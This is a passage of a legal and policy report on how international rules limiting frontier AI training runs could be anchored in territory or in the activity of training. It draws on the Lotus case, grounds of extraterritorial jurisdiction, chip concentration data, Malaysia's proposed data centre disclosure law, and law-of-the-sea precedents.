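# Territory, activity or hardware: what international rules on frontier AI training can be attached to

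## What a rule on AI training can be attached to

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time. It uses many thousands of specialised chips, now often more than a hundred thousand, for weeks or months. An international rule on such runs might cap their size, require a licence, or allow inspections. A state has to apply any such rule, and it can act only on what is within its power: its land, companies based there, goods that pass through its jurisdiction, and firms that want to sell to its people.

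The anchor of a rule is the thing the rule legally attaches to, which gives a state authority over a training run. It can be a place, an activity, a chip, a company or a market. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term, "jurisdictional hooks", for the legal bases on which a government claims authority over matters otherwise outside its jurisdiction. "Anchor" is slightly broader, since a treaty can also attach a duty to something a state already controls. The choice of anchor matters because the parts of one run can be in several countries.

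### What a training run consists of

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to an AI model. The algorithms specify what operations to perform on the data, and the chips perform them. People supply the expertise to combine the three. Training produces the model's weights, which are numbers that encode what the model has learned and are stored as files. The paper argues that computing power is the easiest of these things to govern, because data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that few firms can make and that a government can count or withhold. This matters legally because training depends on particular buildings full of chips, but once it ends, the resulting files can leave the country over a network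 while the chips stay behind.

Several companies may take part in training a model. The developer designs the model, employs the researchers and normally owns the weights. The operator runs the data centre or rents out its computing power, and may be the developer itself or a separate cloud company. A third firm may have designed the chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates chip ownership and chip use separately, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. The two differ greatly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, are not among those five and rent much of the computing power they use.

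One training run can also use several buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network that joins thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) across data centres and regions into a single cluster. Prometheus itself covers several buildings around New Albany, Ohio, and Meta used its first stage to train the Muse Wonder models, according to *Meta Prometheus*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* attributes the spread to shortages of electricity, cooling and space at single sites. Greater distance between sites delays communication, because signals take time to travel even through optical fibre. Prometheus lies within one country. Extending a run across a national border is more a legal step than a technical one, since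 two sites on either side of a border can be closer together than two regions of the United States.

### The example run

Suppose a training run involves five states. The developer has its headquarters in state A. One company from state B designed the chips, and another from state B operates the data centres. The chips are in states C and D. When the model is finished, the developer sells access to it in state E.

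The example run takes 5×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps usually counted to measure a run's size. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for the training of xAI's Grok 4, the largest run whose size is publicly known. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Larger runs have therefore probably taken place without a public figure, and the example is modest for late 2026.

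The number of chips follows from three assumptions. An Nvidia H100, the chip that serves as the common yardstick, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the number format usual for training. It never sustains that rate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for results from other chips. (NVIDIA's engineers draw the same line between "delivered" and "peak" FLOP.) Assume that the run gets 40% of the peak and lasts 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

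- 990×10^12 × 0.40 = 3.96×10^14 operations per second per chip
- 3.96×10^14 × 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 3.4×10^21 FLOP per chip over the whole run
- 5×10^26 ÷ 3.4×10^21 ≈ 146,000 chips

State C houses 100,000 of them and state D the other 46,000, so C's site does about 3.4×10^26 FLOP of the work and D's about 1.6×10^26. Even D's share is large, since no model in Epoch AI's data passed 10^26 FLOP before Grok-3 in February 2025.

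Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the computing power in service at the end of 2025 equaled that of about 12 million H100s, on its more cautious assumption about how long new chips take to enter use. The 146,000 chips in the example run are a little over 1% of that. One installation, SpaceX's Colossus 2, already has 550,000 chips of newer types, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. A rule that counts chips has to specify the type, because a run needs fewer of the newer ones. In a record-setting test, NVIDIA got 1,648 trillion delivered operations per second from each of its GB300 chips, and at that pace about 35,000 of them could finish the example run in the same 100 days.

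### Making law and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish a state's authority to make its law apply to a person, thing or event (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its authority to compel compliance (jurisdiction to enforce). Inspections, arrests and seizures are enforcement. A third kind, jurisdiction to adjudicate, is the authority of courts to apply law to a case, and it matters less here. Different rules govern prescription and enforcement, and the classic source for the difference is a case about a shipping accident.

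On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed it to try a Frenchman for what he had done on a French ship. Turkey replied that it was free to try him unless a rule forbade it.

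In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey. On enforcement, it held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. But it found no general ban on applying national law to people and acts abroad, and held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to do so, subject to particular prohibitions. Turkey had complied with both parts of the ruling, because it punished an act committed outside its territory but arrested the man after he had entered Turkey.

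The strict part of the judgment is the one that constrains State A in the example run. State A can pass a law on how its developer trains models anywhere in the world, but it cannot send inspectors into the data centre in C unless C agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) describes the same constraint on the United States, whose criminal investigators need at least the acquiescence of the host country, and preferably its help. Treaties on mutual legal assistance make such help routine between some countries. A search that US and foreign officials carry out together still has to satisfy the US Constitution, certainly if it involves Americans. States disagree on whether police who copy data from a foreign server without leaving home are enforcing the law abroad, which matters for checking what a data centre has been doing.

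The generous part of the judgment was criticized from the start. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* argues that, as a logical consequence of sovereignty, no national law can bind outside the national territory. Read strictly, that would leave jurisdiction over the conduct of the example run almost wholly to C and D.

### The grounds for applying a law abroad

Current doctrine lies somewhere between Loder's view and the majority's. The usual modern statement of it is the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of US lawyers, judges and scholars, published in 2018. It requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists the six traditional forms of this connection.

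Territory is the simplest basis for a rule. A state may regulate persons, property and conduct within its borders, so C and D each have authority over the chips on their soil. Their authority may extend further. In the *Lotus* case, the Court observed that many countries' courts treat an offence as committed at home if one of its elements took place there. By that reasoning, C could argue that the run is a single act that happens partly in C, and regulate all of it, including the work done by the 46,000 chips in D.

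The effects ground covers conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside the state. Competition law is the standard case. The US Supreme Court has applied the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, to foreign conduct that was meant to produce, and did produce, a substantial effect in the United States. State E could try the same argument once people there use the model. The argument is harder to make during the training run, because E could then point only to effects it expects.

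Under the nationality ground, a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for instance, forbids businesses from bribing foreign officials if they were formed under US law or have their principal place of business in the United States. State A therefore has authority over the developer, and B over the chip designer and the operator. B's position is common. Richardson and colleagues used public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value.

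The remaining grounds for jurisdiction are less useful for regulating training. Passive personality lets a state act against conduct that harms its nationals. States widely accept this for terrorism, but it applies only once there is a victim. The protective principle covers acts by foreigners abroad against the security of the state or a few other fundamental interests. The Restatement's examples, reproduced in *United States v. Campbell* in H2O's open legal casebook, include espionage, counterfeiting and the murder of government officials, all acts "directed against" the state. A commercial training run is not directed against anyone in that sense, though a government that regards a rival's model as a military threat will be tempted to invoke the principle. Universal jurisdiction requires no link to the state, but it covers only piracy, slavery, genocide, torture and a few other offences,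 and nobody has classed model training among them.

| State | Link to the example run | Ground for applying its law | What it can reach on its own soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer's headquarters | Nationality | Managers, researchers, bank accounts, any copy of the weights in A |
| B | Headquarters of the chip designer and the operator | Nationality, over those two companies | Their managers and records; chips that have not yet left B |
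| C | 100,000 chips | Territory | Buildings, chips, power supply, local staff |
| D | 46,000 chips | Territory | The same, for its smaller site |
| E | Customers | Territory for sales; effects for the training abroad | Sales, revenue, any local office |

B has clear authority over the designer, but a chip the designer has sold to a foreign buyer is neither in B nor a national of B. None of the six grounds plainly covers such a chip, so the legal basis of export controls that follow goods abroad is open to dispute. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that the Restatement's drafters did not define "genuine connection" more precisely, and doubts that every territorial link is strong enough. His example is a dollar payment between foreigners that only clears through a US bank account. Data centres raise a similar question. If the cable between C and D crosses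 a sixth state, it is far from obvious that the passing traffic entitles that state to regulate the training run.

Five states can thus have a lawful claim on the same run, and customary international law does not rank their claims. If C orders the operator to keep its customers' records secret and B orders it to hand them over, the operator will have to disobey one of the orders. The 1987 Restatement held that international law obliged states to weigh their interests against those of other states. The Fourth Restatement dropped that duty because its drafters found too little support for it in state practice. Ryngaert agrees that it is not customary law, though he thinks that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality may require some restraint. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* goes further and derives limits on extraterritorial lawmaking from the right of peoples to self-determination.

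Domestic law often restricts states more than international law does. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only at home unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. If B were the United States, a statute on AI training that did not mention foreign data centres would probably not apply to them, even though international law would allow it to. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a valid claim of jurisdiction leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states.

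### What a state may do and what a treaty obliges it to do

The report so far has covered how far one state, acting alone, is permitted to extend its law. A treaty raises the separate question of what each party must control. Discussions of AI treaties often confuse these questions, which can make a rule look much stronger or weaker than it is.

The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the text the Council of the European Union circulated in 2025, separates jurisdiction over an offence from the power to enforce the law abroad. Under Article 22, a party *must* establish jurisdiction over the listed offences when someone commits them in its territory, or on a ship or aircraft registered there. It *may* also do so when the offender or the victim is one of its nationals, or when the offence targets the state itself. The convention leaves intact any wider jurisdiction under a party's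 own law. Where several parties pursue the same conduct, their authorities are to consult one another "as appropriate". Article 5 adds that nothing in the convention entitles a party to exercise, in another state's territory, functions that the other state reserves to its own authorities. A treaty could grant such a right, since the *Lotus* judgment expressly allows enforcement abroad under a convention, but the parties would have to include it in the text.

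The difference matters when some states stay outside the treaty. Suppose A, C and E join a treaty on frontier training while B and D do not. If the treaty obliges each party to control the data centres on its territory, C has to act on its 100,000 chips, while A has no duty but remains free to regulate its developer. D's chips could continue the run alone. At the same pace, they would need about 318 days instead of 100 to complete it, so the treaty would delay the model by about seven months but not prevent it. If the treaty instead obliges each party to control its own developers wherever they train, A becomes responsible for the entire run, including D's part. Because D has not consented to inspections, A would have to control the run from its own territory, through the developer's staff, money and records.

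Training is not itself a ground for jurisdiction. States can agree to ban training runs above a certain size, or to allow them only under a licence, and that agreement creates a duty between them. To make the duty bind a company, each party still needs one of the ordinary grounds, usually territory or nationality.

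## Rules attached to the place where training happens

A rule attached to place obliges each state to control the large data centres in its territory, whoever owns or rents them. In the example run, the duty falls on C and D, whatever the developer's nationality.

### What a host state can do

The usual first step is a register. Norway requires data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. A licence goes further by setting conditions. States already approve the land use and grid connection of a large site, and they can attach conditions to either approval, such as a limit on the number of chips or a duty to report every training run above a certain size. *Compute North vs. Compute South* suggests that a host state could also refuse to let training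 start until an auditor has certified that the algorithms and data comply with local rules.

Once the site is running, the host can demand that the operator's local staff hand over chip purchase records, power readings, customer contracts, and logs of which customer used which chips and when. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists such powers among the risks for American companies, since a foreign government may be able to make them disclose data or change their operations. The same powers are useful for a treaty that relies on hosts. The host can also send officials into the building to count the chips and check the count against the records.

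If the operator refuses to comply, the host state can cut the power. A large data centre depends on a grid connection, transformers and cooling equipment in the host state's territory. In some countries the state runs much of this. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), state-backed bodies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes.

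Cutting the power halts training but doesn't erase the progress already made. Developers save copies of a model's state at short intervals during training, because hardware often fails in large clusters. Suppose C cuts the power on day 50 of the example run and the developer has a recent copy in D. Half of the 5×10^26 FLOP remains. D's 46,000 chips do about 1.6×10^24 FLOP a day, so they need roughly another 160 days, and the model is finished about 110 days late. To keep the run from continuing in D, C needs D to give the same order.

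No other anchor gives a state this kind of power, because the *Lotus* rule keeps A's and B's officials out of the building in C unless C invites them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and one that small states have as much as large ones. A Lawfare article on protecting AI projects from other tenants in shared data centres proposes that US regulators set security standards for such buildings, but concedes that these regulators have fewer tools abroad, where they lack jurisdiction.

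Without a treaty, a host has little obligation to use its powers. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. An ordinary commercial training run violates no such right. Because the duty depends on what the state knows, a reluctant host also has a reason to keep few records, although the Court inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances.

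### Where the chips are

How much a territorial rule can achieve depends on which states take part, and AI computing is unusually concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI dataset, which counted large chip clusters instead of imports, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% in May 2025. Data centres in general are much less concentrated. The United States has 43% of the world's 67.7 gigawatts of capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*, which cites figures from the International Data Center Authority.

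If the 2026 shares are right, a rule that bound only the United States and China would cover about four-fifths of AI computing power. Applying the remaining 18% to Epoch AI's cautious figure of 12 million H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2025 gives about 2.2 million, enough for some fifteen runs of the example's size at once. In practice far fewer could run, because much of that capacity is busy with other work or spread over sites too small for frontier training.

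The number of sites that matter is small enough to inspect. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, Epoch AI had counted just over 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction, three of them in China. Together they account for the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of deployed AI computing power. That is an average of a little under 200,000 H100s per site, more than the example run needs. An inspectorate that watched only these sites would cover the most likely places for a frontier run, but it would miss nearly three-quarters of the world's AI chips, some of which a developer could link together.

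Most states have nothing to inspect. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of the six largest public cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, and recorded which Nvidia chips were available in each of the providers' 187 "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centres. Only 39 countries had a region, and only 30 had one with GPUs. The researchers sorted the world into three groups.

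| Group | States | Most advanced chips on offer in 2023 | What a host could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17, including the US, China, Japan, India and the UK | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | Training |
| Compute South | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia | V100 (2017) | Mainly the use of finished models |
| Compute Desert | All others, including every lower-middle-income and low-income country | None | Neither, by this route |

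Nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The census counts regions rather than chips, leaves out Google's own processors, and omits private clusters such as Meta's. The industry and research experts interviewed for it thought that better data would probably make the American lead look larger.

The bigger problem is that the 2023 classification is out of date. It put Malaysia, which had a single region of V100 GPUs, in the Compute South, and the UAE, which had three cloud regions without GPUs, in the Compute Desert. A frontier training run could now plausibly happen in either country.

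The UAE is building Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster near Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. It is the first phase of a campus planned for up to 5 GW, and The National reports that the later phases exist only as plans. The first 200 megawatts (MW) were due in 2026 and almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* The example run would draw about 200 MW. Its 146,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts in a standard server, need 102 MW, and the servers, network and cooling around them might double that.

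The war has since changed the plan for the 5 GW campus. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and in September Reuters reported that the UAE was reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites, some underground. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit, and fewer of the buildings would be visible to satellites.

Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are operating, and has secured electricity for a 12.3 GW pipeline, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*. Most of this is in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore.

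### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and the chips in them. The immediate cause was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese users, partly through its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix. Under the plan, reported in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), companies that want to build a data centre would disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they bring into the country.

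Operators would also have to report their electricity consumption. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that the duty to declare chips would cover only those under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The Digital Ministry expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

The plan has few existing rules to build on. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not oblige data centres to name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, and officials make verification visits to data centres. Industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 GW of capacity serves the Chinese market, but the trade ministry says operators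 have given it no details about their customers in China. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times finds this unsurprising because operators previously had no duty to disclose such information, most have promised their clients confidentiality, and a company that provides only the building, power and cooling may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

Power readings give only a rough idea of how many chips a site holds and how much computing they do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, an H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, and neither necessarily draws its rated power in use. A site whose chips draw 70 MW might hold 100,000 H100s or 70,000 B200s, and the B200s would do far more computing. The readings are better at revealing missing chips. If a company has imported 100,000 H100s and its building draws 5 MW, the chips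 are either idle or somewhere else. This suits Malaysia's aim of stopping re-export. To enforce a rule on training, the host would need to know what the chips are doing, so it would have to see usage logs or send inspectors. Johari did not say whether the law would provide for inspections.

Malaysia has also shown how fast a host country can act. On 12 November Johari said that if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he could not see which law would let the government investigate it. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia responded by telling its investment agency to notify data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. It is unclear whether the notice legally binds the operators, but no foreign government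 could have issued it.

### What C and D would see

If C and D both adopt the Malaysian plan, C's regulator learns that an operator from B has imported 100,000 H100s and that the site draws more than 70 MW. D's regulator learns of 46,000 chips and a draw of at least 32 MW. These figures don't show whether the chips are being used for one huge training run or by ten thousand small customers, so both regulators have to ask for the logs.

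Each host can still see only its own part of the run in the logs. C finds about 3.4×10^26 FLOP of work and D about 1.6×10^26. If the agreement requires a licence above 2×10^26 FLOP per site, the part in C needs a licence and the part in D does not, so operators can exploit the rule by splitting a run between sites. D can learn that its part belongs to a larger run only if the operator discloses it or if C and D exchange records. A treaty could require that exchange. Without it, each host has to apply a territorial rule to its own part alone.

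A learns nothing about the run by this route, because it has the developer but none of the chips. It has to ask C and D or use its authority over the developer. Conversely, C may be responsible for the training of a model whose developer has no employee in the country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters, cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many are available remotely through the cloud.

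### Lenient hosts and the example of shipping

If some hosts are strict and others are not, developers may train where the rules are weakest. Shipping has the longest record of companies choosing their regulator this way. Under Article 92 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a ship on the high seas is generally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between the ship and that state, but in *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* (1999) the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states may not treat a ship's registration as invalid for lack of that link.

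Several states run open registries, or "flags of convenience", which accept foreign-owned ships for a fee. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register well over 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, most of it for owners based elsewhere. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argued that shipping standards had settled somewhere in the middle rather than collapsing, because ports, unions and buyers of shipping services could shut out the worst ships. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, for instance, European port authorities inspect visiting foreign ships, whatever their flag, and can detain dangerous ones.

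Some differences between AI and shipping make location-based rules harder to avoid, and others make them easier to avoid. An owner can change a ship's flag with paperwork, while a data centre stays where it is and a new one can take years to build. A training run is far easier to move than a data centre. If the saved state of a model is ten terabytes, it can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second link in a little over two hours. However, the developer also needs a large block of free chips at the other end, and those are scarce. There is also no port that every model has to visit, and the nearest equivalent is the market where the developer sells it.

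There is already some evidence that developers move work abroad to avoid restrictions. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Malaysia's government was still checking the story at the time. The Straits Times describes a wider pattern in which Chinese firms that could not import advanced chips after 2022 turned to leasing them in Southeast Asia. These firms were avoiding an American rule about chips, not a host country's rule about training, but developers could avoid a territorial rule in the same way, by moving the work to a place that allows it.

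Other factors explain much of the building boom. Dialogue Earth's *Can Malaysia's AI data centres go green?* attributes Johor's rise to cheap electricity, cheap labour and plentiful land, all of which Singapore lacks. Brookings lists permissive siting rules among the attractions of foreign hosts, along with cheap energy and Gulf investment money. It also notes that location matters less for training than for the everyday use of models, which has to be close to users. Some US counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, and some state legislatures are considering them. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect American cloud companies that face such restrictions to build more in Malaysia, according to The Business Times. This would be a kind of regulatory flight, but from restrictions concerning electricity, water and land rather than from rules about AI.

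No large host is known to license training runs by size, so nobody has directly tested whether developers would move to avoid such a rule. The Chinese case suggests that developers will move when a rule makes a place unusable to them. It is weak evidence that they would move to avoid paperwork or an inspection, and the cost and delay of finding 100,000 free chips elsewhere make that less likely. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues offered one explanation for the American lead that also suggests developers would stay: providers put their largest clusters near the first big customers, and later customers sent their work there.

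A host country can also be lenient unintentionally. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Either Malaysia's customs service missed most of the trade or somebody misdeclared it. A host may also be less willing to inspect when the industry is large. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. According to the International Data Center Authority, as reported by Computer Weekly, public opposition rises once data centres use about 5% of a country's electricity, and governments tend to move from incentives to regulation. That would make hosts stricter about power and water, but it gives them no particular reason to care about the size of training runs.

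### Sites where territory gives an unclear answer

A territorial rule is based on the assumption that every data centre is clearly inside some state and subject to its law. Three kinds of site make that assumption doubtful, and one of them already exists on land.

A digital embassy, or data embassy, is computing capacity in a host country that remains under the law of a guest country. Estonia invented the arrangement after large cyberattacks in 2007. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its essential government records there, and Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes the Estonian premises as having strong inviolability and protections like those of diplomats. Luxembourg's officials have agreed to stay out of the building even though it is on their territory, so the host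 gives up the power of entry that makes territory a useful basis for rules.

Backup copies of state registers need little computing power, and Luxembourg gives up little by not inspecting them. Newer versions are more ambitious. Bahrain has a law that lets foreign states apply their own law to designated cloud facilities. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would create three kinds of hub:

- a private hub, a dedicated site that operates exclusively under the guest country's law
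- an extended hub, where an operator or its customers may run workloads under the guest country's law
- a virtual hub, a shared facility where foreign workloads come under the legal authority of a foreign state

If C in the example run were Saudi Arabia and the 100,000 chips were in a private hub, C might have no law of its own to apply to the training. The treaty would then have to say whether the host or the guest is responsible for the site. The World Economic Forum published a framework for such agreements in May 2026, which asks the parties to settle access rights, disclosure and dispute resolution in advance. It also recommends strict limits on access by the host, a log of every request, and encryption with keys that no intermediary holds. These measures sensibly protect a guest's records, but they would also make it harder for a host to find out whether a guest was training a frontier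 model. An exception for treaty inspections would solve the problem in principle, and a state is more likely to get one before it signs a hub agreement than after.

At sea, which state has jurisdiction over a data centre depends on its distance from the coast and whether it counts as a ship. Up to 12 nautical miles out, the coastal state is sovereign much as it is on land. From there to 200 miles, Article 60 of the Law of the Sea Convention gives the coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over installations built for economic purposes, which would include a data centre fixed to the seabed. A ship in the same waters is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state. A converted ship moored for years as a data centre has features of both an installation and a ship, and the convention defines neither term. Beyond 200 miles, only the flag state has jurisdiction over a ship, and a ship used as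 a data centre could fly a flag of convenience.

Data centre projects at sea have so far stayed close to shore. Microsoft ran a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 and later dropped the idea. A Chinese company finished building an undersea data centre off Shanghai in October 2025, with a planned capacity of 24 MW, about an eighth of what the example run needs. The Japanese shipping line Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and the energy company Kinetics agreed in 2025 to convert a used ship into a floating data centre, which is due to start operating in 2027. A large site on the high seas would need its own power station and a fast data link. If the link were a cable, the state where it comes ashore could cut it.

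In orbit, jurisdiction depends on registration instead of territory. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state on whose registry a space object is carried "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object". Article VI makes states internationally responsible for their companies' space activities and requires them to authorize and supervise those activities. Companies have less choice of registry for a satellite than for a ship, because the Registration Convention of 1975 allows only a "launching state" to register an object, meaning a state that launches it, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. A company could still try to establish itself in a lenient state that is willing to be treated as procuring the launch.

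Orbital computing hardware is at an early stage. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, which it then used to train a very small language model in orbit. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The example run is far from feasible in orbit for now, if only because its chips would need about 100 MW and the solar arrays of the International Space Station supply on the order of a hundred kilowatts.

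If companies do build training clusters in orbit, the state of registry will have a host state's legal authority over them but not its physical access. It cannot send an inspector aboard or have a utility cut the power. It can order the company to switch the satellites off, and it can seize ground stations on its own territory, but the company may also have ground stations in other countries, which are under those countries' jurisdiction.

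## Rules attached to the activity of training

A treaty can also attach its rules to training itself, so that the same rule applies to a run on land, at sea or in orbit. The central clause might forbid anyone to train a model using more than a set amount of computation unless a state or an international body has licensed the run. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans the production of chemical weapons wherever it takes place.

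Training is not itself a ground of jurisdiction, so the parties would have to agree which of them may act against an unlicensed run. The law of the sea has the most developed precedents, because states had to divide authority over waters that none of them owns. They settled on functional authority, which is power over listed activities in an area without general sovereignty over it.

### Precedents from the law of the sea

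A coastal state's exclusive economic zone can extend 200 nautical miles from its coast. The *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea 1982*, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, lists the state's powers there. The state controls fishing, seabed resources and energy production, and has jurisdiction over installations, marine research and environmental protection. Other states keep the freedom to sail, fly and lay cables. A patrol can therefore board a foreign trawler to inspect its catch, but not a passing container ship to inspect its cargo.

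For fishing, the coastal state can demand licences, catch statistics and position reports, and put observers on board. It can arrest a ship that breaks the rules, but it must release the ship promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond, and it may not imprison the crew unless the states concerned have agreed to allow it.

An AI treaty could give inspectors similar powers over large training runs and nothing else at the site. In the example run, they could demand compute reports from the site in C and station an observer there, while C kept its authority over the site's taxes, labour and electricity. Such a narrow power is easier to accept than a general right of entry. Even so, C has less reason to agree than coastal states had, because the economic zone gave them new powers over waters that had been open to everyone, while C would be giving up some of the full authority it already has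 over its data centre.

Any list of activities also leaves some out. Where the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not assign a right in the exclusive economic zone to any state, Article 59 says that conflicts should be resolved "on the basis of equity", considering all the circumstances. This standard is vague, and an AI treaty would often need one like it, because developers change how they build models every year or two.

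Under Article 218 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), a port state may investigate and prosecute a foreign tanker for discharging oil on the high seas, even if the oil never came near that state. The tanker must have entered the port voluntarily, and the discharge must have broken international rules, so the port state cannot apply stricter rules of its own.

If the discharge happened in another state's waters, the port state normally needs a request from that state, from the flag state, or from a state that the discharge damaged or threatened. The flag state can usually take over the case by bringing its own charges within six months, unless it has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules. The only penalty is a fine.

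If an AI treaty had a similar clause, E could fine the developer for an unlicensed run in C and D once the developer chose to sell the model in E. The *Lotus* rule on enforcement would not prevent this, because E would be acting on its own soil. But E could apply only the standard in the treaty, and it would need a request from C, D or A (which resembles the flag state), or from a state that the run threatened. If C, D and A are all indifferent, only a threatened state could make the request, and a threat is much harder to show for a new model than for an oil slick. Port states have seldom prosecuted under Article 218, and lawyers still disagree about whether "discharge" covers exhaust gases.

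Deep seabed mining is the closest model for a licence. A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the convention calls the Area, needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a state. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, explains that sponsorship makes the treaty's rules effective for companies, since the treaty itself binds only states. A company needs sponsorship from its own state and, if another state or its nationals control it, from that state too, but no state is obliged to give it.

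A sponsor must "ensure" that the company complies, which the chamber interpreted as a duty of due diligence. The sponsor has to adopt suitable laws, monitor the company and enforce the rules, but it is not automatically liable if the company breaks them. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise with new scientific knowledge. A sponsor fails in its duty if it ignores plausible signs of risk because the science is uncertain. The chamber held developing states to the same general duties as rich ones, which leaves less room for an equivalent of flags of convenience.

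Under a treaty of this kind, before the example run began, A would have to decide whether to sponsor the developer. It would then have to supervise the run, more closely than a run a tenth of the size. If the developer deceived A despite competent supervision, A would not be in breach. This seems a reasonable division of responsibility, since no government can guarantee how a new model will turn out.

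The seabed system is weak against states outside it. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in the Area. An AI licence would have the same weakness if a state with many chips stayed out.

### Defining training and setting a threshold

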